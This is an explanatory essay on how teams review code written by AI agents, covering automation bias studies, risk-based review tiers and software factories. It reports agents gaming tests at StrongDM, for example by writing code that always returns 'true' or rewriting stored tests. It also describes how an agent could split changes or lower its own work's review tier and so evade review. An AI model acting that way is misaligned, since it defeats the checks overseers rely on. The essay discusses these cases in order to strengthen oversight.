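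*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers and found that 55% had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file agent changes, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. These are opinions and don't show how many faults reviewers miss. Yang and colleagues cite large studies of ordinary code review in which a smaller proportion of the comments on bigger changes were useful.

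The best-known size limit, 200 to 400 lines per review, comes from SmartBear's 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. SmartBear, which sells review tools, counted the defects reviewers found per line but didn't know how many they missed, and people wrote the code. The limit is a reasonable starting point for agent-written code, but it is not a measured threshold.

A team can find PRs that are too large by comparing the time reviewers spend on them with the time a careful reading would take. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer can carefully read 400 lines of payment code an hour. A 2,000-line refund PR then takes five hours. If the engineer approves it after 20 minutes, they either read 6,000 lines an hour or skipped most of the PR. These figures are less useful for judging individual reviewers, who can leave a page open while doing something else.

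The usual answer is to make agents submit smaller changes. Osmani recommends telling them to, since he expects reviewers to reject or rubber-stamp a large, unreadable PR. Bristowe objects that splitting a 40,000-line change into 4,000 ten-line diffs would not help, because a person could read every diff and still miss that the whole change was wrong.

His objection is sound, but it applies to splitting by line count. A PR should instead contain one decision that a person can accept or reject, together with all the code needed to judge it. For the refund feature, this might produce three PRs:

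- The rule for splitting a refund between items, with its tests. This is about 80 lines, and the reviewer can concentrate on rounding.
- The rule for retrying after a timeout, including the relevant code from both the refund function and the support screen. If these were in separate PRs, each retry would look sensible and nobody would see that together they can pay a customer twice.
- The renaming of a database field in 60 files. This may be 1,500 lines long, but a tool can confirm that only the name has changed, so the reviewer needs to judge only whether the new name is a good idea.

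Even a small PR can contain an important choice that is easy to miss, such as refunding customers in store credit instead of to their cards. Jarmak describes a reviewer who looks at a compact diff with passing tests and may still not have seen the riskiest decisions.

### Missing intent

A reviewer can ask a colleague why their code works the way it does. An agent may have weighed several designs, but according to Osmani the harness usually discards that reasoning once the diff exists. He quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The reviewer of such a PR has to work out what the change is meant to do before judging whether it succeeds.

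*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about PRs written largely by AI. Respondents' willingness to spend time on such a PR depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the usual automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. They did not reject PRs just because an AI had written them. The paper calls the work that falls on the reviewer when these four things are missing "reviewability debt".

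They also distinguish whether a change is reviewable from whether it is correct. Reviewers can struggle with a correct change that comes without a reason or evidence, and an incomplete change can be easy to review if its description states its purpose and what is uncertain.

The survey records what reviewers say they want, so it cannot show that they would reject more bad changes if they had it. For catching bad decisions, though, the store-credit mistake is enough reason to show reviewers the owner's request, because they can't spot that mistake without it.

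The record of intent that Osmani proposes for each PR can include that request. For the original refund plan, it might look like this (the details are illustrative):

```
Owner's request: "Customers who return something should get their money back."
Chosen:          Pay refunds as store credit.
Rejected:        Refund to the card, because the provider charges a fee.
Assumption:      Customers will accept store credit. Nobody has confirmed this.
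```

An owner who reads these lines will almost certainly notice that the first conflicts with the second. The same owner might well approve a PR that was instead described as "Adds refunds through store credit, with full test coverage".

The harness should copy the owner's words from the request, since an agent that misunderstood the request will also summarise it wrongly. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that people tend to accept detailed, authoritative-looking PR descriptions without checking them. In its hypothetical example, an agent links a small interface change to an unrelated issue and the PR's author accepts the link. Later agents summarise the change in the wrong context and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise.

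The coding or planning agent can write the other three lines, ideally when it makes the choice, because an explanation written after the code is finished may only justify the result. Even a record made at the time is only the agent's account of its reasons, so the reviewer should treat it as a list of things to check. The agent should include only the choices that a person might reverse, since forty logged decisions would be as hard to review as a large diff.

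### Judging before seeing the AI verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Overlooking a problem is the greater danger when a person works from an AI review, because a list of findings looks complete.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, all but one of them professionals. The developers reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted quality issues such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. They completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions: working without AI, starting from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), and starting from a review that was presented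 as automatic and listed every planted issue.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for those who worked alone, but both groups found a median of 50% of the issues planted in the code. Most of the extra findings were minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two outside developers gave the planted issues an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's additional findings an average of 1.6. ChatGPT also missed serious faults, including a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

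The AI review also influenced where people looked. Developers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371, mostly near the places it had pointed out. They kept 89% of its findings. They were no more confident in the result, and they saved no time, because they had to check each comment against the code.

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers working alone found about half. If the developers who saw those reviews had also searched as well as the others, and their misses had been unrelated to ChatGPT's, they should have ended up with about

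1 − 0.58 × 0.50 = 71%

of the planted issues. They found 50%. The comparison is rough because it combines an average with a median, and some issues were probably hard for both. Still, it suggests that people largely stopped looking for what the AI had missed.

The experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit. Given the reported standard error, the AI review could have done anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a planted issue. AI reviewers have also improved greatly since GPT-4. Developers who received the complete list of planted issues kept nearly all of them, so a good enough AI review would help at whatever point in their own review they saw it. The timing matters for faults the AI misses, and there may be many of these in private code, where AI reviewers do worse.

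Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own comments. They did not test this, and the best evidence for it comes from outside software. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied 199 participants using "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept a recommendation. In one version, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's answer. In others, they had to wait for the answer or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation next to the AI's answer.

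Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a similar preference among software developers in a field experiment at WirelessCar. They generally preferred a tool that presented an AI review at the start to one that answered questions on demand, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the PR was. A team that chooses its review screen by engineers' preference may therefore choose the less effective one.

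It is unclear how far Buçinca and colleagues' result applies to engineers. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake, while the other four all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Engineers reviewing their own payment service may therefore resist a wrong verdict better than Buçinca and colleagues' participants did. However, Tufano and colleagues' participants were experienced developers, and the AI review still narrowed their search.

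For the refund feature, the harness could send any fault that the AI reviewer has reproduced back to the coding agent before the owner sees the PR, so that the owner doesn't read code already known to fail. The owner would then see the request, the decision record, the diff and the test results, but not the remaining AI findings. After the owner records a verdict and the fault they consider most likely, the harness would show the AI findings next to the owner's answer. The owner could then change the verdict, and the harness would keep both versions.

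Keeping both verdicts lets the team count how often the AI findings turned a wrong approval into a justified rejection, and how often they had the opposite effect. This takes extra effort, so the team should reserve it for high-risk changes such as those to the ledger.

### Evidence that could prove the claim wrong

Suppose the coding agent writes: "Double refunds cannot occur because every request carries a unique identifier, which guarantees that the provider processes it only once." The explanation is clear and plausible, but to check it, the owner would have to trace how the code creates the identifier, confirm that a retry reuses it, and find out how the provider treats a repeated request. Many people would accept the explanation without checking it.

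Earlier experiments had often found that explanations did not make people less likely to accept wrong AI answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022) argue that people decide whether engaging with an explanation is worth the effort. In their experiments, participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze, while the researchers varied the effort and benefits of engaging with the task. Explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions. A maze is very different from a codebase, but a proposed route, like a code change with a good test, can be much easier to check than to produce.

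Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer expects a claim to be wrong 2% of the time and would spend two hours to avoid approving a wrong one. Checking the claim is then worth 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 minutes to the reviewer, who will probably do a one-minute check but is unlikely to do a 20-minute one. The reviewer's estimate may also leave out most of the harm, since the company and its customers pay for a double refund. The company can shorten the check as well as ask reviewers to care more.

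A better version of the agent's claim is: "Open test order 1187, press Refund twice, and look at the ledger. If it shows two payments, this claim is false." The owner can do that in a minute without understanding the code. The test covers only one way to cause a double refund, so the claim also needs the results of automated tests with timeouts.

A Microsoft (2024) review of about 50 papers on overreliance reached a similar conclusion. Explanations designed to help people verify an output, first-person expressions of uncertainty, and the AI's critiques of its own work all reduced overreliance. This supports asking the coding agent to list what it did not test. But such a list can steer attention just as an AI review can, so the owner should name the most likely fault independently.

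Rejecting a change must also take little effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Many review tools have the same imbalance, since approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation and perhaps a long discussion. In the refund pipeline, the owner should be able to reject the change with a single sentence, such as "Test order 1187 was refunded twice", and leave the repair to the agent.

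### Rare faults, time pressure and lost skill

Better automated checks can make human review harder. Suppose checks and AI reviewers reduce the share of wrong changes to 2%. An engineer who reviews five PRs a day will then see about one wrong PR every two weeks, and will be right to approve the other 49.

People are poor at finding things they rarely encounter. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* that people searching cluttered images missed a much larger share of target objects when the targets were rare. Yu, Liu and Zhang mention related research on monitoring, which found that people detect less during long periods of watching and respond less to alarms after many false ones. None of this research concerned software, and the size of the effect may differ because reading code is slower and more deliberate than scanning an image. But reviewers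 of agent code face the same long run of uneventful cases.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues) recommends rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. A long run is only weak evidence that a reviewer has become careless. If 5% of changes are wrong, a reviewer who makes no mistakes still has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of approving 20 in a row. A long run should therefore prompt a second person to recheck a few of the approved changes. The team can test the reviewer more directly by planting known faults in some changes.

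Rotation can also bring in reviewers who know the code less well and so catch fewer problems. The refund team could rotate reviews among three engineers who all maintain the payment service. Bringing in someone from an unrelated team would reduce habituation, but that person might not know that the finance department depends on the ledger's column order.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) examined time pressure in medicine. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, they judged half the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model that was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

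The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for a type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and gave up a correct estimate in 38. The researchers divided the 38 cases by all 560 judgements and reported a 7% rate of automation bias. This rate understates how often experts gave in when an incorrect AI estimate contradicted theirs, because the 560 judgements include those where the AI was right. But the experts never repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may just reflect the difficulty of giving the same estimate twice.

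The AI still helped on average. It reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The experts relied more on the AI overall when they faced the countdown. They gave up correct answers 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without, but the mean error in those cases was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. With only 19 cases in each group, that difference is uncertain. A countdown is also different from a queue of waiting PRs, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge.

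The refund team should give reviewers protected time. An engineer who reviews ledger changes could have a fixed hour each morning with no meetings, and the harness could hold non-urgent requests until then. The review screen should not show a countdown or rank engineers by how quickly they approve. If a release is due at five o'clock, the request should arrive early enough that the owner can reject it without missing the deadline.

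More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, so losing experience is a risk. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to monitor the plant and handle unusual events. Handling them takes skill, but the operator no longer gets the daily practice that maintains it. An engineer who has not written payment code for a year is in a similar position when an agent proposes a new way to lock the ledger. Bristowe has the same worry about junior engineers, who develop judgement by reading other people's code and receiving comments on their own.

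The refund team could keep some of this practice deliberately. Each engineer might write one change to the payment service by hand every month and review one agent PR every week without AI findings. A junior engineer could review a PR first and then compare notes with a senior engineer. When a defect gets past review, the people who approved the change could go back to what they saw at the time and work out what would have revealed the fault. Bainbridge's argument supports this kind of practice, but how much an engineer needs is a guess.

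### A one-page review request

The request below applies these ideas to the release of a later version of the refund feature, which issues card refunds instead of store credit. All the details are illustrative.

```
REVIEW REQUEST: refunds, version 7c41e

DECISION
Should support staff start sending real refunds to customers on Monday?

THE OWNER'S REQUEST
"Customers who return something should get their money back the way they paid."

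OPTIONS
A. Start for all orders.
B. Start with refunds of up to $50, at most 20 a day, for two weeks.
C. Do not start yet. Name one thing that must change.

The agents chose to let only the refund function retry after a timeout. They rejected retries on the support screen too, because a customer could then receive the money twice. They also chose to adjust the last item refunded for any rounding difference. They rejected rounding every item up, because the total refund could exceed the payment.

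CLAIMS AND EVIDENCE
1. Refunds for a complete order equal the payment.
   A test of 10,000 random orders found no failures. The same test fails on the
   old version, which refunded $9.99 of $10.00.
2. Money goes back the way the customer paid.
   The reviewer can check this by refunding test order 1187, which was paid with
   a $20 gift card and $20 by credit card. If anything other than $20 goes back
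   to each, this claim is false.
3. No customer receives the same refund twice.
   There were no double refunds in 500 timeouts with the simulated payment
   provider.

The tests did not check whether the real provider ignores a repeated request, and claim 3 depends on this. They also did not cover credit cards that have expired since the purchase or the finance department's Friday spreadsheet, which reads the ledger.

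BLAST RADIUS

We expect 200 refunds a day, averaging $40. If every refund went out twice, we would overpay $8,000 before the nightly comparison with the bank. Under option B, we would overpay at most $1,000 a day.

UNDO PLAN
The engineer on call can switch refunds off in one minute and did so on the test site on Thursday. Switching them off does not recover money already sent. Finance would have to ask each customer to return it.

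YOUR ANSWER
Option A, B or C, with a reason:
What happened with test order 1187:
The fault you think most likely:

The AI review opens after you submit this answer.
```

The harness can fill in the version, the owner's request and the test results. The coding agent drafts the options, choices and untested cases, and the engineer responsible for the service confirms the blast radius and the undo plan. If nobody can complete one of these parts, the request is not ready for review. The page doesn't recommend an option, because a recommendation at the top would make the owner more likely to agree with it.

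An owner who reads the page has a specific reason to hesitate, because claim 3 depends on an assumption nobody has tested. The owner could choose C and ask someone to send the same request twice to the provider's test system. Option B would also be reasonable if the company can accept a possible loss of $1,000 a day. The owner could still choose A, but only after reading that an untested assumption could cost $8,000.

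No experiment has tested this page as a whole, and the evidence for several of its parts comes from studies of mazes, tissue images and paid online tasks. The page also takes longer to prepare and answer than an ordinary approval, so it would be excessive for a change to the confirmation email.

Many teams instead send a link to the diff and ask, "Have you reviewed this?" The owner can truthfully answer yes after scrolling through the code, even if it pays customers twice. A no means only that the owner still has to look at it, so the coding agent has nothing to correct. The question also leaves out what will happen after an approval and what the tests didn't cover.

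A shorter version of the same form works earlier in the pipeline. For the original plan, the decision would have been "Should customers receive their refunds as store credit?" The owner could have answered that without reading any code.

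## Deciding which changes a person must review

A one-page request makes sense for a release that sends real money to customers, but not for a spelling correction in the confirmation email. If a team doesn't decide in advance which changes a person must read, which ones get read will depend on how long the queue is. Osmani cites data from Faros AI, a vendor that tracked 22,000 developers as their teams used more AI. Merges without any review rose by 31.3% because reviewers couldn't keep up, and Osmani points out that nobody had chosen this.

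Practitioners defend three deliberate policies: reading every change, reading no code at all, and reading the changes that carry the most risk.

### Reading every change

Horthy, whose company HumanLayer stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025 and regretted it, now argues that engineers should read every line. He traces the problem to how companies train coding models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same programming problem many times, and training makes the behaviour that succeeded more likely. In his example, the model must fix a Ruby program that crashes because it doesn't check for an empty value. The scoring software undoes any edits the model made to test files, runs the old tests and a hidden new one, and gives a reward only if they all pass. A patch that fixes the crash but makes the program harder to change still earns the full reward.

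The damage from a bad design may appear only months later, when somebody changes one part of the program and breaks another. By then it is hard to trace the damage to the attempt that caused it. Horthy therefore thinks that AI reviewers can raise the minimum quality of code but not solve the problem. He says a model that could recognize good code would probably have written it in the first place.

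That last step is doubtful, because people often spot flaws in a draft that they missed while writing it, and models may do the same. His argument about maintainability is stronger, since human reviewers did relatively well on maintainability problems in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

Horthy also rejects the objection that there is too much code to read. He thinks a team overwhelmed by PRs has too many bad ones, because a PR that needs even a fifth of its code reworked burdens both author and reviewer.

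Reading every change is reasonable when a team will maintain complicated code for years, agrees on designs beforehand and has enough reviewers to keep up. It is also a sensible way to start when a team does not yet know what its automated checks miss. It stops working when reviewers start skimming. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* reports that agents write about 70% of the company's PRs and that people "skim" at least 80% of those.

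Horthy's commercial interests are now mixed. HumanLayer sells planning and review tools, but according to AI Engineer's *Dex Horthy*, Factory announced in November 2026 that it was acquiring HumanLayer, and Horthy now works at Factory. StrongDM, the best-known advocate of not reading code, lists Factory among the companies building software factories.

### Reading no code

A software factory is a pipeline in which agents do most of the work of turning requests into released software. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani calls a factory "dark" if it ships code that no human has read and that only machines have verified. Others call this "lights-off". Both terms come from manufacturing, where a factory staffed only by robots can run with its lights off.

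In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer describes the company's own software factory, where people must not write or review code. They write specifications and scenarios, and agents work on the code until it meets both. McCarthy argues that this became possible in late 2024, when long runs of agent work began to accumulate correct results instead of errors.

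StrongDM's team started with ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true", and could also rewrite tests stored with the code. StrongDM therefore describes the desired behaviour in scenarios, complete user stories that it often stores outside the codebase, and uses a language model to judge the results. It measures "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. The agents' software runs against "digital twins", working copies of outside services such as Slack and Jira, so StrongDM can run thousands of scenarios an hour and simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services.

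These are serious defences against agents that write code to fit the tests, but a high overall score can hide serious failures. If 996 of 1,000 refund scenarios satisfy the user, the score is 99.6%, even if the software refunds customers twice in the other four. Some scenarios must therefore pass every time. A twin, such as the simulated payment provider in the refund tests, can also differ from the real service. McCarthy gives no figures for defects or incidents, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works.

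Horthy replies that verifiers, the tests and judges that replace human readers, are not yet good enough. A scenario shows how the software behaves today but not how hard it will be to change. According to PostHog, he suggests testing whether code "passes all verifiers for an incrementally-divulged spec". The agent would receive the requirements in stages, so a design that couldn't accommodate the later ones would fail. But future requirements differ for every codebase, and nobody knows them in advance. PostHog thinks agents would design better if they could see how customers use the product, and it sells tools that collect this information.

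Another objection concerns responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) notes that StrongDM builds security infrastructure. It argues that the company's policy of not reading code inverts how people assign responsibility for software, and that regulation is not prepared for this. A company that reads no code should at least name a person who is responsible for the results.

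Other accounts suggest where the policy can work. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who ships about 40 PRs a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans, runs an automated gate before each merge, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. He works alone and has no ten-year-old system to protect. *Designing Software for Software Factories* advises against starting a new product this way, because factories work best when agents have existing patterns and contracts to follow. Tessl, a vendor, claims to send 65–70% of its own PRs through a dark factory, but mentions a bug that took dozens of PRs to fix.

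Reading no code is reasonable when mistakes do little harm or the team can undo them, when people can express the right behaviour in scenarios that agents can't alter, and when the team would accept having to throw the code away. Even PostHog's requirements for a lights-off factory include having people decide on high-risk PRs, so that policy also partly selects changes by risk.

### Reading the changes that carry risk

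Osmani thinks agents now write too much code for people to keep reading every line, but he doesn't want to leave all review to agents. He wants people to concentrate on changes where a mistake would have serious consequences, on whether a change is worth making, and on behaviour nobody specified. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (Osmani, 2026), he also includes places where automated backpressure fails or where somebody has to make a trade-off about maintainability.

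This policy suits most teams with real users, since their changes typically range from spelling fixes to new payment rules. It requires reliable tests for the changes nobody will read, and a way to identify risky changes before anyone reads them.

### How much review a change is worth

The calculation for the plan review also works for a single change. A review is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

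where *p* is the chance that the change is still wrong after the automated checks, *d* the chance that the review catches the fault, *L* the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* the cost of the review. *L* excludes the repair that the team would have to make in any case.

Suppose a review catches 60% of faults. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) A configuration change is wrong 0.5% of the time, and a wrong one costs 2 hours. Reviewing it is worth

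0.005 × 0.60 × 2 = 0.006 hours,

or about 22 seconds. A payments change is wrong 2% of the time and costs 200 hours, including the harm to customers. Reviewing it is worth up to

0.02 × 0.60 × 200 = 2.4 hours.

Rough estimates are enough to separate these two changes, because one review is worth 400 times as much as the other. If the payments loss is a quarter of the estimate, that review is still worth 36 minutes. If the configuration loss is four times the estimate, that review is still worth less than a minute and a half.

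The reviewer should spend at most 2.4 hours, and often less. Suppose half an hour of reading catches 45% of faults in the payments change and two hours catches 60%. The first half hour saves 1.8 hours on average, while the next hour and a half saves only another 0.6. After half an hour, the reviewer should switch to a different kind of check, such as refunding a test order.

The formula is less useful for rare disasters. A change with one chance in 10,000 of destroying 20,000 hours' worth of ledger records would justify 1.2 hours of review. But no team has enough experience to distinguish one chance in 10,000 from one in 1,000, so a change that could do this much damage should get a review however unlikely the damage seems.

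The formula also leaves out what people learn by reading code. Osmani says the second job of review is to spread knowledge across a team. HumanLayer's engineers lacked that knowledge when they had to repair code that nobody had read for months. The formula therefore undervalues review of code that a team will keep for years.

### Sorting changes into tiers

A team can estimate the three quantities once for each kind of change and assign each kind to a review tier, since nobody will estimate them for every PR. Osmani bases the amount of review on blast radius, how long the code will be in use and how many people need to understand it. Reversibility and novelty also matter.

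The harm from a faulty change depends mostly on its blast radius and whether it can be reversed. A wrong colour on the support screen can be fixed in the next release, but money paid to the wrong customer may never be recovered. Mistakes are more likely when a change does something new, and tests written for older behaviour are less likely to catch them. A poor design can cause more trouble in code that will be used for years. Ownership determines who should review a change. If one engineer understands how the ledger prevents simultaneous changes, that engineer should review any change to that code. If nobody understands it, the change needs closer review.

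The refund team could use three tiers:

- Low: the automated checks and an AI reviewer must pass, and a person reads only a random sample.
- Middle: an engineer who did not direct the agents also reads the diff.
- High: the person responsible for that part of the service must approve the change, using a one-page request. If that person directed the agents, a second engineer reads the code.

Eight changes might then fall into these tiers (the details are illustrative):

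| Change | What decides the tier | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in the confirmation email | It does little harm, and the next release can fix it | Low |
| Draw a one-off chart from a copy of last month's refunds | The code can't touch live data, and the team will delete it tomorrow | Low |
| Add a sort button to the support screen | It copies buttons that already work | Low |
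| Update the library that writes log files | The whole service uses it, but the team can restore the old version | Middle |
| Add a weekly refund report for managers | Wrong totals could mislead people for months | Middle |
| Cut the payment provider's timeout from 10 seconds to 3 | More timeouts cause more retries, which could pay customers twice | High |
| Change how the service splits a refund between items | A mistake would pay customers the wrong amount | High |
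| Delete ledger records more than seven years old | Nobody can restore them | High |

A change goes into the highest tier that any of its properties requires. If the team averaged the properties instead, the small size of the timeout change could cancel out the danger of a double refund. A person must also approve the ledger deletion right before it runs, because approving the code doesn't establish that this is the right time to run it.

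The tier should also determine the automated checks. Osmani would run a linter on a configuration change and have someone glance at it, but a payments change would need type checks, tests, review by two different AI reviewers and the system's human owner, and a security review. The timeout example shows why "configuration" is too broad a category for the low tier. Yang and colleagues also advise matching both human and automated review to the complexity of a PR.

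### Why the author is a poor guide

Osmani recommends setting the level of review by the risk of the change ("Tier by risk, not by author"). He advises against the simpler scheme of giving agents' code a full review and colleagues' code a lighter one.

Knowing whether AI helped write a change does help estimate the chance of a mistake. Osmani cites a study by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, of 320 PRs written with AI and 150 written by people alone. The AI group had about 1.7 times as many issues. If the chance of being wrong rose by the same factor, review of the illustrative configuration change would be worth 37 seconds instead of 22. That increase is far smaller than the 400-fold difference between a configuration change and a payments change.

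In some teams, labeling code as AI-written no longer distinguishes one change from another. Fung (2026) writes in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that every commit on Anthropic's Claude Code team has help from Claude by default, and that she doesn't think she has seen an unassisted one in four months. A rule based on authorship would also tempt people to submit an agent's code under their own name. A more useful test is whether somebody understands the change and can answer questions about it. An engineer who wrote the code by hand usually can, while one who typed a single request to an agent may not be able to.

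### Predicting review effort

Some researchers have tried to sort PRs automatically as soon as they open. Dao, Pham and colleagues studied 33,707 agent-written PRs from 2,807 open-source repositories in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026). They counted the reviews and comments on each PR and called roughly the top fifth "high cost". They used a machine-learning model to rank the PRs based on facts available when each PR opened, such as the number of lines added, the types of files changed and the length of the description.

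If maintainers reviewed only the 20% of PRs the model ranked highest, they would see 69% of the high-effort ones, compared with about 20% if they chose at random. The model ranked a random high-effort PR above a random lower-effort one about 96% of the time, but this fell to 83% on repositories that were not in its training data. Ranking by size alone scored 93% on the same measure for later PRs but 65% on unfamiliar repositories. A language model that relied on the PR's description scored 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

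The model predicts effort, which is a poor proxy for risk. A harmless change to 60 files might get many comments and the one-line timeout change none. Dao and colleagues examined the high-effort PRs their model had missed and found small ones that looked safe but stalled because the agent could not handle subjective feedback.

A lack of comments doesn't show that a PR was sound either. In the same data, 28.3% of the PRs merged within about a minute, which left little time to read them. The share was 42.9% for OpenAI's Codex and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. This large difference may reflect how developers use the two tools more than the quality of the code.

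Dao and colleagues recommend flagging PRs with more than 500 added lines and quickly rejecting complex ones that arrive without a plan. They accept that this could be unfair to large but necessary rewrites, and suggest exceptions for PRs linked to a known issue. These rules could help open-source maintainers, who receive many unsolicited PRs, but a company can't reject a necessary ledger change just because it is large.

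Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, used the same collection of agent PRs along with human-written ones and reached a more cautious conclusion. They could only modestly predict how many comments a PR would receive or how long it would take to merge from the information available when it opened. They suggest that reviewers' availability and each team's habits strongly affect both. The two results are compatible because identifying the fifth of PRs that need the most review effort is easier than predicting an exact number of comments or hours.

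Pansuriya and colleagues were much better at predicting whether a project would accept a PR. Their best models had an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 means the model found every accepted PR and never wrongly predicted acceptance. That is less impressive if projects accept most PRs, because predicting acceptance every time would score about 0.95 if they merged nine in ten. Reviewers also accept some wrong changes, so a prediction of acceptance doesn't show that a change is correct. Pansuriya and colleagues recommend using such models only as advice.

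A forecast of effort can help a team reserve a reviewer's time or ask an agent to split a large PR before anyone reads it, but neither the forecast nor an agent's opinion about risk should lower a change's tier. Osmani has Claude Code or Codex sort incoming PRs into those that look safe, those that need work and those that are high-risk. He spends a few minutes confirming the safe ones, reads the high-risk ones carefully and makes every merge decision himself. He doesn't report how often the agents sort correctly, so a team that copies him should let an agent raise a change's tier but never lower it.

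### How Anthropic narrowed human review

Anthropic's Claude Code team moves code to a lower tier gradually. Fung, who directs the team's engineering, says Claude handles style, finds and fixes bugs, and adds tests. Domain experts review security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, the points where a system accepts data or commands from something it can't fully trust. Lawyers advise on how much legal risk to accept, and product managers and designers judge matters of taste.

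In *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* (Wu, Shihipar and Willison, 2026), two Anthropic employees say that critical parts of Claude Code have code owners, who are responsible for the quality of those parts and must approve every PR that touches them. The system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model, is one such part. An AI reviewer also examines every PR, and it is now the only reviewer for some changes to the product's outer layers.

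The team took more than six months to reach that point. At first, people reviewed everything. The team stopped requiring human review for certain files once it saw that the AI reviewer was catching all the issues in changes to them. After an incident, the team finds the PR that caused it, changes the AI reviewer to catch the fault, and adds the PR to a permanent set of test cases that later versions of the reviewer must also pass. The team also runs its full set of evaluations before adopting a new model.

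This is a better basis for removing a human reviewer than a general impression that the models have improved. But "all the issues" includes only the issues somebody noticed. A reviewer that misses one fault in ten would still have a 12% chance of catching twenty in a row. Once people stop reading those files, the team can no longer make the comparison that justified the decision, and it may discover later misses only through incidents. Wu and colleagues give no incident rates from before and after the change, and Anthropic sells the AI reviewer.

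The refund team could use a similar procedure for the support screen. For several months, engineers would review every change without seeing the AI reviewer's findings, and the harness would record what the engineers and the AI each found. If the AI reviewer missed nothing serious, simple changes to the screen could move to the low tier. The payment rules would stay in the high tier however well the AI reviewer did, because one missed error there could cost more than years of review.

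### How tiers fail

The most obvious failure is putting a risky change in the low tier because it looks routine. A harness that sorts by file type or size would do this with the timeout change, which alters one number in a configuration file. To prevent this, the team should base tiers on what the code controls. It could list every setting that affects payments, permissions or stored data, and have the harness assign the high tier to any PR that changes one of them.

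A large change can also go unreviewed if it is split across several PRs. Suppose one PR adds a retry setting that is off by default, another adds a retry button that appears only when the setting is on, and a third turns the setting on. Each looks harmless, but together they can make the service pay customers twice. An agent told to keep its PRs small may split work this way without anyone intending to avoid review. The harness should group all the PRs from one request and assign a tier to their combined effect. A person should then see the whole change before the PR that activates it can merge. Work split across several requests needs a further check, such as a weekly review of the combined changes to each sensitive part of the service.

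Tier lists also go out of date. Suppose the confirmation email is in the low tier, and an agent later adds a link that lets customers approve a refund. The email now affects payments, but it is still listed as text. Osmani describes a similar problem in projects that gain users while their developers keep the review habits they had when nobody depended on the code.

Each entry in the list of file tiers should have an owner and an expiry date. Unless the owner renews the entry by that date, the file returns to the high tier. New files should also start in the high tier. The harness can raise a file's tier automatically when the file begins to call payment code. The team should revisit the list after an incident or a change of model. Changes to the list belong in the high tier, because otherwise an agent could lower the tier of its own work.

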